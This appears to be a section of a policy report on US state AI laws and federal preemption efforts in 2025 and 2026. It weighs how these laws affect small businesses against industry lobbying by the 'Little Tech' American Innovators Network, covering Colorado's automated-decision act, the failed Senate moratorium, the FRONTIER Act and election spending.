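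Samantha Gordon of TechEquity described the duties in AB 1018 as simple. In the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), she said the bill only required companies to test their tools for bias and to tell people when AI plays a role in decisions about them. That was a fair summary of the bill's aim, but the text also called for audits and record-keeping that a small firm would have found harder. The testing requirement was dropped before the notice requirement.

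Colorado's replacement act leaves the state's ban on discrimination in place. A shop that rejects women because of its software breaks the same law as one whose manager rejects them, and neither using software nor following the new act is a defence. But Colorado has removed the duty to look for discrimination before somebody complains, which matters most for bias that no individual can see. In the example of the 2,000 shops, every rejected woman could receive a notice, correct her data and win a review by a trained person without anyone discovering that the software favours men, because finding a pattern takes testing. The old act might also have missed the bias in many shops because of the gap in its exemption, but it would have required larger employers to look for it and the software's maker to use reasonable care.

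Individual applicants lose less under the new act, which defines human review more carefully than the old one did. The reviewer must look at the evidence and may not simply defer to the software. But a deployer no longer has to give the main reasons for a refusal, so an applicant may not know what to dispute.

None of this affects catastrophic risk much. Neither Colorado act required a laboratory to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon, and the 2026 act places no duties on a laboratory whose chatbot falls outside it. Some researchers think legislators have paid too much attention to catastrophe. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, quoted in the article on KQED's website, thought SB 1047 showed that California's lawmakers were neglecting specific forms of discrimination. The two kinds of law address different harms, and a state could pass both. California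 enacted neither in 2024, because AB 2930 died and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month later.

### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the same day that businesses must start to comply. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, which says it represents more than three million businesses of all sizes, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on the Chamber's behalf that such a promise is not binding and that the state had published no figures on compliance costs.

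The complaint about timing is fair and resembles the one small European firms made about missing technical standards. Technology and banking groups also criticized the short deadline, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. But EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) was still telling companies in *A view from DC* to expect the Colorado duties on 1 January. California's privacy rules on automated decisions start the same day, but they apply only to businesses that meet the thresholds in the state's privacy law, which leaves out most small firms. Colorado's act has no such threshold. A small firm that ignores it runs little risk of a fine at first, because only the attorney general can enforce the act and he usually has to give a firm 60 days to correct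 a mistake. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would take up two-fifths of one employee's time.

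## Small business in the campaign to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

From January 2027 the furniture shop will have to follow Colorado's act on automated decisions if it uses AI to hire there, unless the federal government overrides the act first, which lawyers call preemption. Since May 2025 technology companies, their investors and the Trump administration have pushed for preemption, often arguing that small firms cannot follow fifty sets of rules. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law.

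### Floors, ceilings and fifty rulebooks

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can override state law expressly, or a court can find a conflict. The federal rule may be a floor or a ceiling. If Congress gave AI laboratories 15 days to report a dangerous incident, a floor would let New York keep its stricter 72-hour deadline and would override only longer state deadlines. A ceiling would make the deadline 15 days everywhere. A moratorium stops states from regulating and need not replace their rules with a federal one.

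The argument about small firms is based on fixed costs. Suppose a company sells hiring software in ten states and pays a lawyer $8,000 to deal with each state's law. The $80,000 bill is 8% of revenue for a firm with sales of $1 million, but 0.008% for one with sales of $1 billion.

That is a disadvantage, but "fifty" sets of rules exaggerates it. A firm can often follow the strictest rule everywhere. For example, a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. This does not work when each state requires a differently worded notice. States also copy each other, as New York copied California's frontier AI law. Above all, a shop in Denver that hires people in Denver has to follow only Colorado's rules. The argument is therefore strongest for companies that sell AI products across the country and weakest for businesses that only use them.

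### The moratorium that the Senate removed

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, suggested stopping states from regulating AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, a large company, told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of regulation (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

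Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. They later made the ban a condition for states to receive certain federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. It worried Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, because it threatened her state's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against unauthorized voice clones. In the last days of June, she and Senator Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year ban that would spare state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness.

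Goodwin (2025) explains that under the compromise, the spared laws still could not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. But a law that makes a chatbot company respond when a child mentions suicide burdens an AI system on purpose. More than 130 organizations made roughly this objection, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of statements against the amendment released by Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought that even the ELVIS Act would lose its protection. The Writers Guild of America East asked people to call their senators. Megan Garcia, who had also campaigned for California's chatbot law, wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity".

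On 30 June Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate deleted it early the next morning by 99 votes to 1, with even Cruz voting for deletion.

There is good evidence that parents and musicians influenced the result. Chow (2025), in *Marsha Blackburn*, attributes Blackburn's reversal to loud criticism, especially from campaigners for children's online safety. Axios (2025) says her main motives were Tennessee's AI laws and her long effort to pass children's safety laws. Her own statement, in the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), lists parents and Tennessee's creative community among those she had worked with against the technology companies. Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation* treats the vote as a victory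 for creative groups.

*On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, counts 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who also spoke out against the moratorium. The moratorium came close to surviving despite the lopsided vote. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and Jim Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media agreed that the moratorium had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. The campaigners only had to block a proposal, as in the defeat of SOPA, and their influence depended largely on Blackburn, who already cared about both of their causes.

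### From an executive order to the FRONTIER Act

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge these laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Trump argues in the order (White House, 2025) that having fifty state regulatory regimes makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups".

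Some start-ups feared that the executive order would prolong uncertainty, Bellan (2025) reported in *Trump's AI executive order promises 'one rulebook'*. An order cannot repeal a state law, so a firm would have to keep obeying the law while the courts decided whether the law was valid. Alan Butler, the head of the privacy group EPIC, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's, and EPIC denied that the agency had that power either.

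On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. The bill would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

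Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter technology laws, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

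The sponsors narrowed the preemption in their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would not affect state rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, or laws that apply to everyone. In November Trahan proposed going further by making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

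The FRONTIER Act could strengthen safety provisions for the largest laboratories even though it overrides state law. It would require independent audits, a requirement only Illinois has enacted. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, far more than California allows. The 2025 moratorium, by contrast, would have weakened state laws without adding any federal ones.

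The bill has not become law. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats won control of both chambers in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to survive the election, though a federal standard may follow.

### Who belongs to "Little Tech"

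The phrase "Little Tech" comes from investors. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) used it for start-ups and called bad government policies the greatest threat to them. In April 2025 their firm and Y Combinator launched the American Innovators Network with three AI and energy companies, Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. According to Axios (2025), the network planned to work in Washington and the states, and its first director came from Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm.

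A year later the American Innovators Network (2026) published a list of 31 partners. They include Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, which is listed both under its own name and through its start-up programme, Speedrun. Most of the others sell AI products or services, such as the drone maker Skydio and Slingshot AI, which offers a mental health service. Scale AI, which supplies training data, is also a partner, although Meta had bought almost half of it in 2025. The list does not seem to include any business that, like the furniture shop, buys AI and sells something else.

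The network's programme reflects this membership. American Innovators Network's *AI Entrepreneurs Need Champions in Congress* calls for national rules on how companies design and build models, and for legislation to protect developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. It would let states keep their authority over harms from the use of AI. Start-ups that train models would therefore have a single set of rules for that work, but a business that uses AI in ten states would still have to follow each state's rules on its use.

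In practice the network has also opposed state rules on use. In New York, besides advertising against the RAISE Act, it sent legislators a memo against that bill and two others. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reports that the memo warned of legal trouble for teachers and for people who support victims of domestic violence. Those warnings may have been fairer to one of the other two bills, which was broader than the RAISE Act. But the American Innovators Network's petition *Stop the RAISE Act* also warned that early-stage start-ups might have to close. Very few early-stage companies spend enough on one model to reach either of the cost thresholds then in the bill.

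Another page, American Innovators Network's *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, invited visitors to tell the governor to veto the act. Those who gave a phone number and ticked a box agreed to receive automated calls and texts from the network. Uber used the same method with its complaint button, but the network can also ask the same people to act again.

### Ninety advertisements and two chatbot bills

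The network's best-documented campaign was in California in the summer of 2025. It opposed AB 1064, a bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote the state's bills on automated decisions. AB 1064 would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the bots were "not foreseeably capable" of harm such as encouraging suicide. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, found in Meta's public library of political ads that the network had spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 ads about California politics. More than two dozen attacked AB 1064, saying it would "hurt classrooms", and dozens of others attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills.

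Lima-Strong also compiled the two sides' reported spending on lobbying the legislature in the first half of the year. These sums cover all the bills each group worked on.

| Group | Position on AB 1064 | Lobbying, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Against | Nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | Against | Nearly $200,000 |
| Common Sense Media | For | Over $94,000 |
| CCIA, a computer industry association | Against | $60,000 |
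| American Innovators Network | Against | $40,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | For | $1,500 |

The network was a minor spender, and others also wanted the bill stopped. Its objection that the bill was too broad had some merit. The bill would have required companies to ensure that a child's companion bot did not put "validation of the user's beliefs" above accuracy, and a small maker of tutoring software might struggle to prove this in court. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress argued that the definition of a companion covered almost any AI tool.

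The legislature passed AB 1064 and the milder SB 243 in September, and the network asked Governor Newsom to veto both. On 13 October he signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, writing that its restrictions were broad enough to amount to a ban on such tools for minors. Chamber of Progress and CCIA had opposed AB 1064 but accepted SB 243 once its author softened it. The network therefore got its way only on the bill that these larger groups also opposed, which gives no sign that its separate appeal on behalf of start-ups carried much weight.

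Children lost protection in both cases. The veto blocked a duty to make companion bots safe for children before release. Before SB 243 passed, it lost its requirement for outside audits, and Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support.

### Election money and small-business events

Much larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, the committee that tried to defeat the RAISE Act's author, Alex Bores, raised $50.8 million with its affiliates in 2025, according to federal filings cited in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. Sludge (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave the same amount. By April 2026 the two investors had added another $25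 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Meta set up a separate committee for state races and planned to put tens of millions of dollars into it, according to PYMNTS (2025).

The network's main aim is a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (WYSU, 2026).

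In August 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce and the San Jose chamber invited Representative Sam Liccardo to meet local small business owners. In its press release, *U.S. Chamber, San Jose Chamber Host Representative Liccardo for Roundtable* (2026), the US Chamber said that small firms need "regulatory certainty". It also said that six in ten small businesses in California use AI and that over 80% of those had taken on staff in the past year. The hiring figure means little without the same figure for firms that do not use AI, because growing businesses may simply be more likely to buy new software. The press release quotes Liccardo and an official from each chamber, but none of the owners.

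### Tracing a campaign and measuring its effect

Researchers and reporters usually detect corporate-funded grassroots lobbying, which critics call astroturfing, by tracing its funding and staff. In 2024, Meta's advertising library made it possible to trace more than 150 advertisements to the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* put their cost at $150,000 to $190,000 and found that they repeatedly claimed AI regulation would harm small businesses and China would overtake the United States.

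Shared staff are weaker evidence of coordination. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* lists former employees of Targeted Victory at Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and Leading the Future's affiliated non-profit, Build American AI. The first director of the American Innovators Network had also worked at Targeted Victory. This shows that the campaigners know each other and may share methods, but people in a small profession also move between employers without coordinating.

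Some activity never appears in public records. In May 2026, Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), citing a WIRED investigation, accused Build American AI of paying for influencer posts that viewers could not recognize as advertising. Uncovering outright forgery can require legal powers. In 2021, New York's attorney general concluded that broadband companies had funded a campaign that sent federal regulators more than 8.5 million comments in the names of real people, nearly all without their consent.

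It is harder to establish whether such campaigns influence legislators, because groups spend most where a vote is already close. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which Michigan legislators would get phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the probability of a vote for the bill by about 12 percentage points. That is a large effect, but the callers were real constituents and no rich industry was fighting over the subject. Legislators may well discount calls that they suspect a company has paid for.

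Election spending has produced mixed results. In April 2026 Sludge found that the industry's committees had won nearly all the races they had spent money on, though a committee can achieve that by backing likely winners. In June Fortune (2026) looked at 35 elections and concluded that AI companies on both sides were getting very little for their money. The committees may still influence officials who want to avoid becoming the next target, an effect that would not show up in election results.

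### Real members and rich opponents

The people behind these groups can fairly answer that Slingshot AI and its fellow partners are real companies, and that lawyers cost them proportionally more than they cost Google. Olson's theory also predicts that they would need somebody richer to organize them. In July 2026 nearly 200 start-ups and allied firms, including Y Combinator and Proton, urged Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight models (Constantin 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They warned that a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic. A firm that has built its product on such a model would lose the model at once, so this complaint does not depend on a theory about investment.

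Investors' interests differ from those of founders and customers. The political scientist David Karpf told Gazetteer SF that Little Tech advocacy defends the right of large companies to buy small ones, so that venture capitalists can cash out. A small business that uses AI would usually prefer to have more suppliers competing with one another.

Safety groups have rich backers too. By June 2026, committees that favour AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on that year's elections, compared with $22 million from the "pro-innovation" side, according to Fortune. Anthropic backs one of these committees, which spent $450,000 in support of Bores, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropy, funds both the Tech Oversight Project and Tech Policy Press, which published Lima-Strong's article and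 disclosed the connection. Large donors matter on both sides, but having one is not enough reason to dismiss a group's argument, and it is more useful to check what the group says about the law.

### Which state laws a small user has to follow

Campaigners for preemption often cite the number of state AI bills, which the American Innovators Network and Andreessen Horowitz both put at more than 1,000 in 2025. Most bills fail, however, and many that pass do not apply to small businesses. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) names three subjects that states were then examining: how chatbots treat children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Of these, only rules for employers are likely to affect an ordinary small business. An article on Andreessen Horowitz's website calls for policymakers to build a better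 record of what state AI laws cost. This is a fair request, but it implies that the cost is not well documented.

The table takes the furniture shop with 30 staff and checks it against a selection of the main state laws.

| State law | Must the shop comply? | Effect of the FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | No | States could add no new duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports |
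| Colorado's act on automated decisions | Yes, if AI helps it choose staff in Colorado | None; it regulates deployers |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | Yes, if it relies on software to discipline or fire staff in California | None |
| Connecticut's rule on AI and mass layoffs | No, it has too few workers | None |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | No, unless it offers a companion chatbot | None |
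| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Only if it imitates someone's voice | None |

The shop therefore has very few AI laws to follow, and the FRONTIER Act would not lift any of them, because the duties it would preempt have never applied to small users. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, as saying the bill focuses only on a "handful of companies".

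Small businesses might gain indirectly from an override if laboratories passed their compliance costs on to customers. Suppose three different state laws cost a laboratory with $5 billion in revenue an extra $10 million a year, and it raises its prices by 0.2% to cover this. A start-up that spends $50,000 a year on the laboratory's models would pay $100 more. An override would save the start-up that $100, but the start-up would also lose any benefit from stricter state rules on its supplier.

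The 2025 moratorium would have helped the shop much more directly, because its first version would have blocked Colorado's rules along with all the others. The main federal threats to such rules are now the Justice Department's lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement. If either succeeds against Colorado, the shop will not have to give the applicants it turns down a notice or an occasional human review.
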